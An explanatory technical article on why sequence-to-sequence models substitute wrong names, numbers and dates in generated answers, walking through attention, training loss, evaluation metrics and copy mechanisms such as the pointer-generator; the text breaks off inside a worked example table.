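# Wrong names, numbers and dates in answers generated from a passage, and copying from the source as a remedy

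## Answering from a passage and the substitution error

In question answering from a passage, a computer program receives a question and a text and must answer from that text. Some programs mark the answer in the text, and others write their own sentence. Programs that write their own sentence sometimes make a substitution error, which means they replace the correct name, number or date with a similar but wrong one in an otherwise good sentence. One of the main remedies is to let the program copy words from the passage.

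Mitra (2017), in *A Generative Approach to Question Answering*, compared two versions of one model. One example question was "when was the death penalty abolished?" According to the passage, the United Kingdom carried out its last executions in 1964, abolished the death penalty in 1998, and in 2004 joined a European protocol that prohibits bringing it back. The passage also gives 1608 as the year of the earliest death penalty in Britain's American colonies. The version that could only write words from a fixed list answered 1964. The version with a copy mechanism, which lets a model output a word from the passage by pointing to its position, answered 1998.

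This is one chosen example, so it shows that the error happens but not how often, though Mitra reported that the model "often" replaced correct entities with similar incorrect ones. It also shows why people miss such errors. The answer is a year, as the question requires, and the year relates to the right subject in the right country, so a reader without the passage has no reason to doubt it. A reader who checks the passage will find 1964 there, in the same sentence as the correct year. Another fault that Mitra found, in which the model repeated itself and wrote "urinary urinary bladder the the tube", is obvious even without the passage.

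### Marking a span and writing a sentence

Extractive answering avoids part of the problem. The program picks a span, a stretch of consecutive words in the passage, and returns it unchanged, so it cannot give a year that the passage lacks. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a large test of this kind, with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, whose answers crowdworkers highlighted in the text. Dates and other numbers made up 19.8% of the answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues analysed and proper names another 32.6%, so over half were of the kind that substitution errors affect. An extractive program can still pick the wrong span. The simple statistical model that they tried found the right sentence 79.3% of the time but matched the exact answer only about 40% of the time.

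Generative answering, in which the program writes the answer word by word, became attractive because a bare span from the passage is often a poor reply. Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016), in *MS MARCO*, collected about a million real questions from the logs of Microsoft's Bing search engine and had people answer them from web passages. They had voice assistants and smart speakers in mind. For the query "tablespoon in cup", one editor might answer "16", which means little when read aloud, and a second editor would rewrite it as "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." The information for an answer may also be spread across a passage or even several documents. Mitra similarly objected that extraction makes the very strict assumption that the answer is always one piece of the passage, and that a program that predicts spans would need to predict several whenever several regions contribute.

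It is unclear how much of this required generation. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) describes a purely extractive system that did well on MS MARCO by submitting spans from the passages in place of written answers. The paper concludes that web documents mostly contain the answers to Bing queries in extractable form, but cautions that this was an initial experiment with limited comparability to other systems. On this evidence, the case for generation, at least for search queries, rests more on the form of the answer than on its content. Writing whole sentences makes answers more readable but adds the risk of getting names and numbers wrong.

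The same contrast exists in summarization, where much of the research on copying took place. An extractive summary consists of passages from the source, usually whole sentences, and an abstractive one may use new words.

### How the model writes an answer

Both of Mitra's versions were sequence-to-sequence models, which are networks with an encoder that reads an input text and a decoder that writes an output text. A program first splits the text into tokens, which in these early models were normally whole words, numbers or punctuation marks.

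The decoder can only write tokens from a fixed vocabulary chosen before training. Mitra's vocabulary had 30,000 words. A word missing from it is called an out-of-vocabulary word, and a plain generator can only write it as UNK, for "unknown". The last line of the death-penalty passage, as Mitra printed it, gives the reason for the colonial sentence of 1608 as UNK. The problem is most visible with names. In *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017), the summarization paper whose copying design Mitra adopted, a plain sequence-to-sequence model summarized a news article about the Nigerian president Muhammadu Buhari. Its summary began "UNK UNK says" because neither of his names was in the vocabulary.

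The encoder turns each word of the source into a list of numbers that represents the word in context. The decoder then writes the answer one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, adds one word to the answer (roughly speaking, the most probable), and uses that word as part of the input for the next step. An early mistake therefore stays in the sentence, and the rest of the sentence has to fit it.

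The decoder uses attention to connect the output with the source. At each step the network computes an attention distribution, a set of weights over the source words that add up to one and indicate which words the decoder is drawing on. See and colleagues illustrate it with the summary "Germany beat Argentina 2-0". To produce "beat", which the article does not use, the model may put most of its weight on "victorious" and "win". The network averages the encoder's numbers according to these weights and uses the result in the next prediction. In a plain generator, the decoder therefore receives a blend of numbers rather than the source word itself. Even with nearly all the weight on "1998", the model still has to select that year from the 30,000 entries in its list.

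Training uses pairs of a source text and an answer written by a person. At each step the model receives a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the correct next word, and the penalty for the whole answer is the average:

loss = −(1/T) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂) + … + log P(w_T)]

Here T is the number of words in the human answer and P(w₁) is the probability the model gave its first word. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the total, 0.5 adds about 0.69, and 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training adjusts the network to make the total small. In a ten-word answer, the year supplies one of the ten terms and is weighted the same as "the". No term measures whether the answer agrees with the passage. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this objective does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful, and that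 a text that conflicts with its source can still have a reasonable likelihood.

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

An output is faithful if it agrees with the given source, whether or not the source is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. In the death-penalty example, the passage alone is enough to show that 1964 is unfaithful. Factuality is harder to judge because the question names no country, and different countries abolished the penalty in different years.

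An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to the passage. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input text states that Google was founded in 2001, so a model that answers 1998 gives the true date but contradicts the text. Whether that is a fault depends on the task. Someone who asks what a contract or a medical record contains wants the date in the document, and a silent correction would hide the document's error.

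Researchers call unsupported output hallucination and usually divide it into two types. Maynez and colleagues define an intrinsic hallucination as one that misrepresents material in the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds material a reader could not infer from the source. Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had chosen to run for mayor of London. One model called the rival candidate Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because the article mentions Khan and the office but does not connect them in that way. Another model changed Goldsmith's name to "Nigel Goldsmith", and the "Nigel" is extrinsic. An extrinsic hallucination can also be factual, such as "2016" as the year of the election, which is correct although the article never gave it.

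The terms are now used differently for current language models. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, keeps "intrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the input but redefines "extrinsic" as output inconsistent with the training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes the change to the move from specific tasks to open-ended generation, and notes that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. In the Google example, *The Map of Misbelief* classes the answer 1998 as intrinsic because it contradicts the input. Under the definition of Maynez and colleagues, which depends on where the material came from, the same answer would be extrinsic because the input never mentions 1998.

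*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) offers a finer scheme for summaries. It sorts errors into seven categories, and substitution errors fall mainly under three of them. Its illustrations all draw on one short text, which reports that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak, and that a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely in the year the text was written, although clinical trials had started.

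- An entity error puts the wrong participant into a statement: "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019."
- A circumstance error gets the time, place or manner wrong: "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014."
- An out-of-article error brings in information that the source lacks: "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine."

Mitra's 1964 is a circumstance error of the same kind as the Ebola one, since each date appears in the source but belongs to a different event. The categories can overlap, though. "Entity" and "circumstance" describe the role of the wrong item in the sentence, while "out of article" describes where it came from, so a date that appears nowhere in the source could reasonably be labelled "circumstance" or "out of article". Annotators could mark several categories for one sentence. They agreed less on the category than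 on whether there was an error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 on the type of error, even among sentences that all three annotators had rejected.

### Why the usual scores miss one wrong year

Human annotation is slow, so most experiments score answers automatically against human-written reference answers. Exact match gives an answer one point if it is identical to a reference, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and zero otherwise. A system's score is the average over all questions. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the answer to get precision and by the length of the reference to get recall, then combines the two into one score between 0 and 1. Both measures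 are still used, for instance in *LitSeg* (2026), a paper on answering questions about literary texts.

Suppose the reference is the ten-word sentence "The United Kingdom finally abolished the death penalty in 1998." The scores below weight precision and recall equally.

| Answer | Correct year? | ROUGE-L | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United Kingdom finally abolished the death penalty in 1964. | No | 0.90 | 0 |
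| Britain ended capital punishment in 1998. | Yes | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1998 | Yes | 0.18 | 0 |

The wrong answer shares nine of its ten words with the reference, so it scores much higher on word overlap than the two correct answers. Exact match gives all three a zero, so on full sentences it cannot separate a false year from a harmless change of wording. It would work perfectly if the reference were the single token "1998". This is one reason Rajpurkar and colleagues counted ease of evaluation among the benefits of span answers. Moving to written sentences made substitution errors possible and also made them harder to measure.

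Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task*, noticed the problem in the scoring of real systems. They wrote that wrong or missing entities "affect little" in such scores, especially when the entity is a number. In one of their examples, the question was how long the Qin dynasty took to unify China. An answer with the correct figure, ten years, scored 0.45 on ROUGE-L, while a shorter answer without it scored 0.53. They then had annotators grade answers from five systems. On questions about entities, the correlation between ROUGE-L and the human grades was 0.49 for individual answers, and it rose to 0.62 when they added a bonus for each correct entity. To use the bonus, someone has to list the correct entities for every question.

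The link is even weaker for summaries. Maynez and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.16 between ROUGE-L and human judgments of faithfulness, where 1 would mean that both ranked the summaries in the same order. Pagnoni and colleagues compared types of error and found that ROUGE-L was best at detecting content from outside the article, while its correlation with the group of errors that includes wrong entities and circumstances was negative. A higher ROUGE-L score is therefore poor evidence that a model makes fewer substitution errors.

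### Three causes

The scores and categories above do not identify what went wrong inside the model, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another. In a vocabulary error, the output layer writes a related word that the passage does not contain, such as a neighbouring year. In a selection error, the model takes an item of the right kind from the wrong place in the passage. For example, the plain model of See and colleagues named Bedene as the tennis player Andy Murray had beaten, but Murray's opponent was Thiem, and the article mentioned Bedene only in connection with an earlier tournament. In a memory error, an association learned in training overrides the passage. This is probably why a model would answer 1998 when its input dates Google to 2001.

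The wrong year in Mitra's example, 1964, appears in the passage, so the error is one of selection. Mitra's inspection of the attention weights fits this explanation. When a question asked for a year, nearly every year in the passage got more weight than the surrounding words, and the decoder still had to pick the correct one.

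## Why a generator writes a similar but wrong name or date

A plain generator chooses each word of its answer in a few steps of calculation, and an error at either of two steps can produce the wrong year. The attention weights may fall on the wrong part of the passage, or the output layer may turn the right information into the wrong word. See and colleagues describe the calculations for their summarization model, and the version of Mitra's model without copying works in much the same way.

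### One step of the decoder

The encoder turns each source word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It reads the text in both directions, so the hidden state for "1998" reflects the words around the year as well as the year itself. The decoder has its own list, the decoder state, which summarizes the answer so far.

To produce the next word, the network first gives every source word an attention score:

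eᵢ = v · tanh(W_h hᵢ + W_s s + b)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of source word i and s is the decoder state. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Training sets v, W_h, W_s and b so that source words that help predict the next output word tend to get high scores.

The network then converts the scores into attention weights with a function called softmax:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … ]

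A word whose score is one point higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. With these weights the network averages the hidden states into a single list, the context vector:

h* = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …

Finally, the network joins the context vector to the decoder state, passes both through two layers of learned weights, and applies softmax again, this time over the whole vocabulary:

P(w) = softmax(V′(V[s, h*] + b₁) + b₂)

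Each word in the vocabulary has an output vector, which is its row of V′, and a bias, which is its entry in b₂. To score a word, the network multiplies each number in the word's output vector by the matching number in the first layer's output, adds up the products, and adds the bias.

The passage enters this last formula only through h*. The formula does not connect the "1998" in the passage, which is a hidden state, with the "1998" in the vocabulary, which is a row in a table. The network has to learn that link from examples, separately for every name and year.

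The averaging can be considerable. Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura (2016), in *Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation*, studied an English-to-Japanese translation model with the same kind of attention. The entropy of its attention weights, a measure of how widely they spread, was 3.81 bits per word, the same as for an even split over about 14 source words. The decoder therefore rarely received one word unmixed with others, though the blend may still be readable because the lists contain hundreds of numbers and one word may dominate.

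### A small example with three years

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, one that is high for years and one that differs between years. Let "1998" in the passage be (4, 1) and "1964" be (4, −1). If the attention weights are 0.7 on 1998 and 0.3 on 1964, the context vector is the weighted average, (4, 0.4). Averaging leaves the first number, which the two years share, at 4, but shrinks the number that distinguishes 1998 from 1964 from 1 to 0.4.

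Now let the output vectors be (2, 0.5) for 1998, (2, −0.5) for 1964, and (2, 0.4) for 1997, a year not in the passage. If we leave out the decoder state and the biases, the scores and probabilities are as follows.

| Output word | Score with all attention on 1998 | Probability | Score with attention split 0.7 to 0.3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 8.5 | 44% | 8.20 | 38% |
| 1997 | 8.4 | 40% | 8.16 | 37% |
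| 1964 | 7.5 | 16% | 7.80 | 25% |

Even with perfect attention, the correct year gets less than half of the probability because 1997 has almost the same output vector, and this can lead to a vocabulary error. Splitting the attention mostly raises the probability of 1964, the other year in the passage, which makes a selection error more likely. If 1997 were the more common word in the training data and received a bonus of just 0.2 as a result, it would have the highest probability in both columns.

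### Why similar words get similar vectors

Training tends to produce the closeness of the output vectors in this example. Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023) note in *EMO*, a paper on training objectives for language models, that training moves a word's output vector towards the internal states at which that word was the right continuation. Years follow similar phrases ("in", "since", "abolished in"), so their vectors move in similar directions. The same applies to the surnames of tennis players and the names of countries.

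Arthur and colleagues used this property to explain why their model translated "I come from Tunisia" into Japanese as "I'm from Norway". They point out that representing words as lists of numbers has a large advantage, because whatever a model learns about "dog" partly carries over to "cat". The drawback is that the model often produces words that seem natural in the context but do not match the source. Older translation programs rarely made this mistake because they relied on stored pairs of phrases, so they could only translate "Tunisia" into something that had appeared as its translation at least once in the training data.

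Similar vectors can also bring in a third word when the decoder has two good candidates. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word*, discuss a sentence about a jester who must choose between "the king or the woman". The next word should be "king" or "woman" with roughly equal probability. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the output vectors of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram, so that

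king + woman = queen + man

GPT-2 scores a word by multiplying its output vector by the model's current state. The vectors for "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man", so the two pairs also have the same total score, whatever the state is. If "king" and "woman" are the correct words, no state can rank both of them above both "queen" and "man". Chang and colleagues say that the much larger GPT-3.5 still had this problem to some extent. They did not study years, but if years form similar patterns, a model split evenly between two years in a passage would also give more probability to years that the passage never mentions. Some vocabulary errors may then begin as uncertainty about which item to select.

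### How frequency tips the balance

When two words fit a context about equally well, how often each appeared in training can decide which one the model writes. *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation* (Nguyen and Chiang, 2017) analyzes a model that translated an Uzbek sentence ending "says American scientist Anthony Fauci" as "says James Chan". The model's top three candidates for the name were Chan, Fauci and Jenner. All three appeared in the training data in connection with immunology, but "Chan" appeared more often than "Fauci". Margaret Chan used to head the World Health Organization, and Edward Jenner invented the smallpox vaccine.

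This model scores a word by multiplying the length of the word's output vector, the length of the decoder's state vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, then adding the word's bias. The cosine measures how well the word fits the context. The state's length was 19.5 for all three names. The last column below shows the softmax over the three names' scores alone.

| Surname | Vector length | Fit (cosine) | Bias | Score | Share |
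|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan | 5.25 | 0.144 | −1.53 | 13.2 | 57% |
| Fauci | 4.69 | 0.154 | −1.35 | 12.8 | 38% |
| Jenner | 5.23 | 0.120 | −1.59 | 10.7 | 5% |

Chan scored higher than Fauci because its vector was longer, even though Fauci had the better fit and the better bias. With a vector of Fauci's length, Chan would have scored about 11.6, and Fauci would have won by roughly three to one. Nguyen and Chiang found that vector length generally rises with a word's frequency, except among the most common words. Bias showed the opposite pattern, so common words in their models got their advantage from vector length.

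They then forced all output vectors to have the same length. Translation scores improved significantly on eight of nine test sets, and some wrong names and numbers disappeared. One of their unmodified models had changed 34 deaths in India to 700. Two unmodified versions had given the wrong location for an aid conference in Kenya, one writing Afghanistan and the other Myanmar. With equal lengths, the model got 34 and Kenya right. It still got Fauci's name wrong, now writing "UNK UNK", so frequency explained only some of the errors.

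Nguyen and Chiang's second change addressed the blend of information in the decoder's state, which covers the source word, its neighbours and the output so far. They suspected that this blend leads the model to choose words that suit the context but don't match the source word. They added a second, direct path to the output layer, which used the same attention weights to average the source words' vectors from before the encoder had mixed in their neighbours. The model then wrote "Anthony Fauci". On the ordinary path, Chan still fit slightly better than Fauci (0.546 against 0.522), but on the direct path Fauci fit much better (0.762 against 0.150).

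This is good evidence that a name gets lost after the attention step, when the ordinary path processes the word. Both paths used the same attention weights, so the attention had already found the right word. The figures may exaggerate the problem for a plain generator, though, because the two paths were trained together. Once the direct path could separate the names, training did less to make the ordinary path separate them too.

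Arthur and colleagues got a similar result by giving their model a dictionary. At each step they raised the scores of the dictionary's likely translations of the source words that had the most attention. They measured what share of the rare words in the reference translations, those with fewer than eight appearances, the model produced. On travel phrases the share rose from 17% to 50%, but on Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, a harder test, it rose only from 18% to 19%. They observed that copying is a special case of their method in which the dictionary translates every word as itself.

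### Wrong words in news summaries

The plain summarizer of See and colleagues made the same kind of error within a single language. They report that it often replaced an uncommon word with a more common one, even when the uncommon word was in its vocabulary. In the article about Muhammadu Buhari, the new president is confident that the government can "thwart criminals and others contributing to nigeria's instability". According to the summary, it "will be able to destabilize nigeria's economy", which is nearly the opposite. "Thwart" is a verb, so this is not strictly a substitution error, but the mechanism is probably the same. The model could write "thwart", since "thwart criminals" appears in the next sentence of its summary. "Destabilize" is not in the article, but "instability" is, and attention to that word may have helped produce the error.

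The summary of Andy Murray's tennis match gets a number wrong in this way. Murray lost the first set 3-6 and won the next two, but the plain model wrote "6-3, 6-4, 6-1", which turns a comeback into a win in straight sets. The article as See and colleagues print it never has 6-3, and they do not mark 3-6 as out-of-vocabulary, so this looks like a vocabulary error. Frequency may have contributed. Match reports usually give the winner's games first, and winners win most of their sets, so 6-3 is probably much more common in such reports than 3-6, though See and colleagues did not count how often each score appears.

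The model got the name of Murray's opponent, Dominic Thiem, wrong in another way. The vocabulary included "dominic" but not "thiem", so the best the model could have written was "dominic UNK". It wrote "UNK bedene" instead. This vocabulary would render Aljaz Bedene, another player in the article, the same way, because it lacked only his first name. The model seems to have followed the wrong player's name throughout, which makes this a selection error. The gap in the vocabulary may still have encouraged it, since the output layer could produce "bedene" but not "thiem".

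In further examples from the paper's appendix, the plain model changed the number of children from 600,000 to 25 and replaced the comedian Cecily Strong with the singer Mariah Carey. It also called a New Zealand rugby player "dutch", which See and colleagues tentatively attribute to a European slant in the news articles.

Similarity does not explain every error. In the tennis summary the model also wrote "maze" where the article has "assimilation", though the words have little in common. Arthur and colleagues found "extramarital affairs" translated as "soccer". Training adjusts the vectors of rare words only a few times, so some may end up in more or less arbitrary places. The resulting errors are easier to recognize than a neighbouring year.

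Expanding the vocabulary to include more of the missing names did not help when See and colleagues tried 150,000 words instead of 50,000.

| Vocabulary of the plain model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 words | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 | 4 days 14 hours |
| 150,000 words | 30.49 | 11.17 | 28.08 | 8 days 21 hours |

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure shared single words and shared pairs of words. All three scores fell by more than the 0.25-point margin of error that See and colleagues give. They do not explain the drop, but the account above suggests a reason. The extra 100,000 words are the rarest in the vocabulary, so the model has few examples from which to learn their vectors, and each one also competes with the words that were already there. Being able to write "thiem" helps little if a more common surname nearly always scores higher. The larger vocabulary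 may still have corrected a few names, since ROUGE is a poor measure of substitution errors.

### Choosing between the years in a passage

All of this concerns a decoder that has the right information but writes the wrong word. The wrong year that Mitra reports, 1964, is a different case because it appears in the passage. Mitra presents the error as a reason to add copying, but the model could already reproduce a word from the passage and reproduced the wrong one.

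The model replaced 1998 with 1964, a year from the same sentence. The output layer could in theory have made this error by itself, as in the example with three years, but that would be quite a coincidence, because the vocabulary presumably contained many other years, several of them much closer to 1998.

Mitra's description of the encoder suggests how the selection goes wrong. Before the decoder starts, the network compares every passage word with every question word and adds a weighted mixture of the question to each passage word. In one of Mitra's examples, the word "long" in the question puts most of its weight on "6-7 months" in the passage. This matching is good at finding the right type of answer. A question with "when" likewise brings out all four years in the death-penalty passage.

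To choose between 1998 and 1964, the network needs hidden states that link 1998 with abolition and 1964 with the last executions. Both events concern the end of the death penalty in the same country, and the two years are only a few words apart, so their hidden states may differ very little in anything relevant to the question. If 1964 gets slightly more attention, the answer will be wrong even if every later calculation works perfectly.

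For this reason, helping the output layer reproduce words would not by itself prevent the error. A copy mechanism that points to the passage with the same attention weights can copy 1964 as easily as 1998. Mitra's version with copying did answer 1998, but one pair of answers is not enough to tell whether copying improved the choice of year or the better answer was due to chance.

The simplest way to tell the two errors apart is to check whether the wrong item occurs in the source. If it does not, as with 6-3, the model must have supplied it from its vocabulary or from an association learned in training. If it does, as with 1964 and "bedene", a selection error is more likely. The attention weights can support the diagnosis, but they do not reliably show which word the decoder used. Nguyen and Chiang found that the weights in some of their models were consistently one word off. The translations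 could still be correct, because a word's hidden state also contains information about its neighbours. But when a program used the weights to fill in two unknown words, it inserted "But Deutsche" where the text had "Deutsche Telekom".

### Why training does little to discourage a plausible wrong year

Since the training penalty depends only on the probability of the correct word, a model that gives 1998 a probability of 0.5 pays the same whether the other half went to 1964 or to "soup". Ren and colleagues describe this as treating all other words as "equally incorrect", and they show what it means for the adjustments that training makes. For each word in the vocabulary, the slope of the penalty with respect to that word's score is

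- P(w) − 1 for the correct word
- P(w) for every other word

To reduce the penalty, training raises the score of the correct word and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability. If the wrong year 1964 has a probability of 0.3 and "soup" has a probability of 0.0001, training lowers the year's score 3,000 times as much. It does so only because the year is more probable. If "soup" had a probability of 0.3, training would lower its score by the same amount, even though no reader would believe that answer.

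A model can remove most of the penalty without learning to choose the right year. As a rough calculation, a model that spread its probability evenly over the 30,000 words of Mitra's vocabulary would have a penalty of about 10.3 at the position of the year. If it learned to choose equally among the four years in the passage, the penalty would fall to about 1.4. That is 87% of the possible improvement, but the model would still be wrong three times out of four. In a ten-word answer, the remaining 1.4 adds only 0.14 to the average penalty per word, even though removing it would provide nearly all the value to the person who asked the question.

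Ren and colleagues also object to treating all wrong words alike, but for the opposite reason. They want training to be more lenient towards harmless alternatives, such as "happy" for "glad". They therefore add a second penalty, based on the angle between the output vectors, which is larger when the model puts probability on a distant word than on a close one. In their tests this made generated text more like human writing. For names and dates it would probably work in the wrong direction. 1964 and 1998 appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are close, and the penalty for confusing them would be small even though the answer would be false.

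## How the pointer-generator copies words from the source

A plain generator uses its attention weights to combine the vectors of the source words into one, then predicts the next word from the result. A copy mechanism uses the weights directly as probabilities for the source words. If "1998" in the passage has 55% of the attention, copying gives 1998 a probability of 55%, even if the output vectors of 1998 and 1997 are very similar. The pointer-generator network of See and colleagues, which Mitra adopted for question answering, combines copying with ordinary generation so that the model can also write words that aren't in the passage.

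### From blending to pointing

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015), in *Pointer Networks*, introduced the idea for geometry problems. One task was to find the convex hull of a set of points, which is the polygon that a rubber band would form around them. The answer is a list of some of the input points, so the possible outputs change with every input, and a sequence-to-sequence model with a fixed output list needs separate training for each number of points. Vinyals and colleagues looked at the attention weights of such a model and saw that they were already pointing at the correct answer in the input. They therefore removed the fixed list and the blending, and used the weights as the output:

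P(the next output is input item i) = aᵢ

With 50 points, the model with ordinary attention found the exact hull 38.9% of the time and the pointer network 72.6%. Vinyals and colleagues decided against having a network write the coordinates of each point, because the coordinates might not match any input point and they expected the outputs to become "blurry" over longer sequences. Similarly, a summarizer can write 6-3 for a match in which no set ended 6-3.

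Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*, used pointing to answer questions from a passage. In their example, the passage reports UFO sightings in January and in March, and the question asks for the month of a sighting. Both months are correct, so a model may divide its attention equally between them. A model that blends the word vectors would then compute a vector halfway between January and March and choose the closest other word, which Kadlec and colleagues found to be February in word vectors trained on Google News. Their model instead adds up the attention on each word of the passage and picks its answer from those totals, so it can only answer January or March.

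Pointing therefore rules out vocabulary errors. But a pure pointer network can't write any word that is missing from the passage, so it is unsuitable for answers in full sentences. For these, a model needs to be able to both copy and generate words, and to decide which to do at each word.

### Two early ways to combine copying and generation

Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, built a model called CopyNet in which the two compete directly. It gives every vocabulary word a generation score and every source word a copying score, and applies a single softmax to all of them:

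P(w) = [exp(generation score of w) + sum of exp(copying score) over every occurrence of w] / Z

Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the scores in both lists. In CopyNet, the balance between copying and generating depends on how large the scores in each list are, because there is no separate number for that choice. The copying scores have their own learned weights, separate from the attention that produces the context vector.

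CopyNet also has a component for copying phrases. After it copies a word, it passes the hidden state at that source position to the next decoder step. This state includes information about the word's location in the source, which makes it easier to copy the word that follows. Gu and colleagues found that CopyNet could copy fairly long segments full of out-of-vocabulary words in this way.

One experiment tested exact copying on artificial data. Each of 200 rules turned one string of symbols into another, and most required the model to reproduce one or two random strings of up to 15 symbols. All the symbols came from a vocabulary of 1,000, so the test did not depend on unknown words. An output counted as correct only if every symbol was right.

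| What the rule required | No attention | Attention | CopyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the string out | 100% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Copy the string once | 3.3% | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| Copy the string twice | 1.5% | 22.3% | 98.3% |
| Copy one of two strings | 2.9% | 40.7% | 68.2% |
| Copy both strings | 0.0% | 2.6% | 77.5% |

The model with attention had every symbol in its vocabulary and could attend to the right place in the source, but it still rarely reproduced two strings without a mistake. This supports the view that blending loses information about exact words. CopyNet did worst when it had to copy one of two strings, even though copying both requires a longer output. It may sometimes have copied the wrong string, which would be a selection error, but Gu and colleagues do not break down the mistakes.

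*Pointing the Unknown Words* (Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) keeps copying and generation more separate than the pointer-generator does. Its model has one softmax over the vocabulary, another over the positions in the source, and a small network that estimates which of the two to use. In this design, often called a hard switch, the model outputs the single best candidate, either a vocabulary word or a source position. If 1998 is a candidate in both lists, the model does not add its two probabilities.

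During training, a rule determines which words the model should copy. In one version of their summarizer, Gulcehre and colleagues marked only words that were too rare for the vocabulary, which gave 2.7 pointers per 100 training examples. In another version they marked names, which gave 161 per 100. When a marked word appeared several times in the source, they always chose the first occurrence. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, which has some of the same authors, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) also trained the pointer only on out-of-vocabulary words and chose the first occurrence.

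The hard switch works well for the rare words it targets. In a small test, Gulcehre and colleagues trained a network to output the rarest word in each sequence of seven words from a vocabulary of 600. Using the pointer for the 60 rarest words reduced the error rate from 48.2% to 17.4%.

A model that has learned to copy only unknown words is less suited to preventing wrong years. Both 1964 and 1998 are probably common enough to be in a vocabulary of 30,000 words, so the model would leave them to the generator, which can produce one word in place of another with a similar output vector. See and colleagues gave errors of this kind, such as "destabilize" for "thwart", as a reason to let the model copy any word.

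### The pointer-generator's formulas

The pointer-generator has an explicit switch, as in the model of Gulcehre and colleagues, but it adds the probabilities from copying and generation together. At each step it computes a generation probability:

p_gen = σ(w_h · h* + w_s · s + w_x · x + b)

Here h* is the context vector, s is the decoder state, and x is the vector for the previous word of the answer. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training determines the values of w_h, w_s, w_x and b. Mitra used the same formula without the term for the previous word.

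The probability of writing a word w is then

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (sum of aᵢ over every position i where w occurs)

P_vocab is the plain generator's probability for the word, and aᵢ is the attention weight on source position i. The model is a plain generator when p_gen is 1 and a pure pointer when p_gen is 0. For values in between, a word can receive probability from both parts.

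At each step, the model can write any word in its fixed vocabulary or in the current source. See and colleagues call this combined set the extended vocabulary. An out-of-vocabulary word such as "thiem" has a P_vocab of zero, but the model can still copy it from the source. If a word does not appear in the source, such as "defeated" in a summary of the Murray match, its attention weights sum to zero and all its probability comes from generation.

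The encoder reads every unknown word as the same UNK, so it has to tell them apart by the surrounding words. Nallapati and colleagues point out that this can be enough, since the hidden state at each position also reflects the neighbouring words. To copy "thiem" and not another unknown name, for example, the model has to rely on nearby words such as "dominic" and "austrian". Once the pointer has found the position, the program can look up the word in the source text.

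The three designs differ as follows.

| | CopyNet | Hard switch | Pointer-generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between copying and generating | One softmax over both | Separate switch, one or the other | Separate switch, probabilities added |
| Source of the copying weights | Scores of their own | Usually the attention weights | The attention weights |
| Words that it learns to copy | Any word in the source | Unknown words or names | Any word in the source |

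See and colleagues give two reasons for departing from CopyNet. An explicit p_gen lets the model raise or lower the probability of all copied words at once. They also thought attention and copying were similar enough in purpose to share one set of weights. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017), a paper on writing reports from tables of data, points out another difference. With a separate switch, the items in the source compete only with each other for the copying probability, whereas in a shared softmax they also compete with words that the model can't copy. So in the death-penalty example, the pointer only has to rank 1998 above the other words of the passage.

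The pointer-generator's switch adds only 1,153 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the 21,499,600 in the plain model of See and colleagues. The added parameters are b and one weight for each number in the switch's input. The context vector supplies 512 of those numbers (256 for each direction in which the encoder reads), and the vector for the previous word supplies 128. The remaining 512 come from the decoder state, which in this type of network consists of two lists of 256. Copying itself needs no new parameters because the attention weights already exist. Ten extra vocabulary words would add more parameters than the switch does, since each would need an input vector of 128 numbers as well as an output vector.

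### A worked example with two years

Suppose the next word in the model's answer should be the year 1998. The generator gives 1998 a probability of 0.20 and the wrong year, 1964, a probability of 0.30. The attention weights are 0.55 on 1998 and 0.25 on 1964. Let p_gen be 0.3, so the weight on copying is 0.7.

| Year | From generation | From copying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
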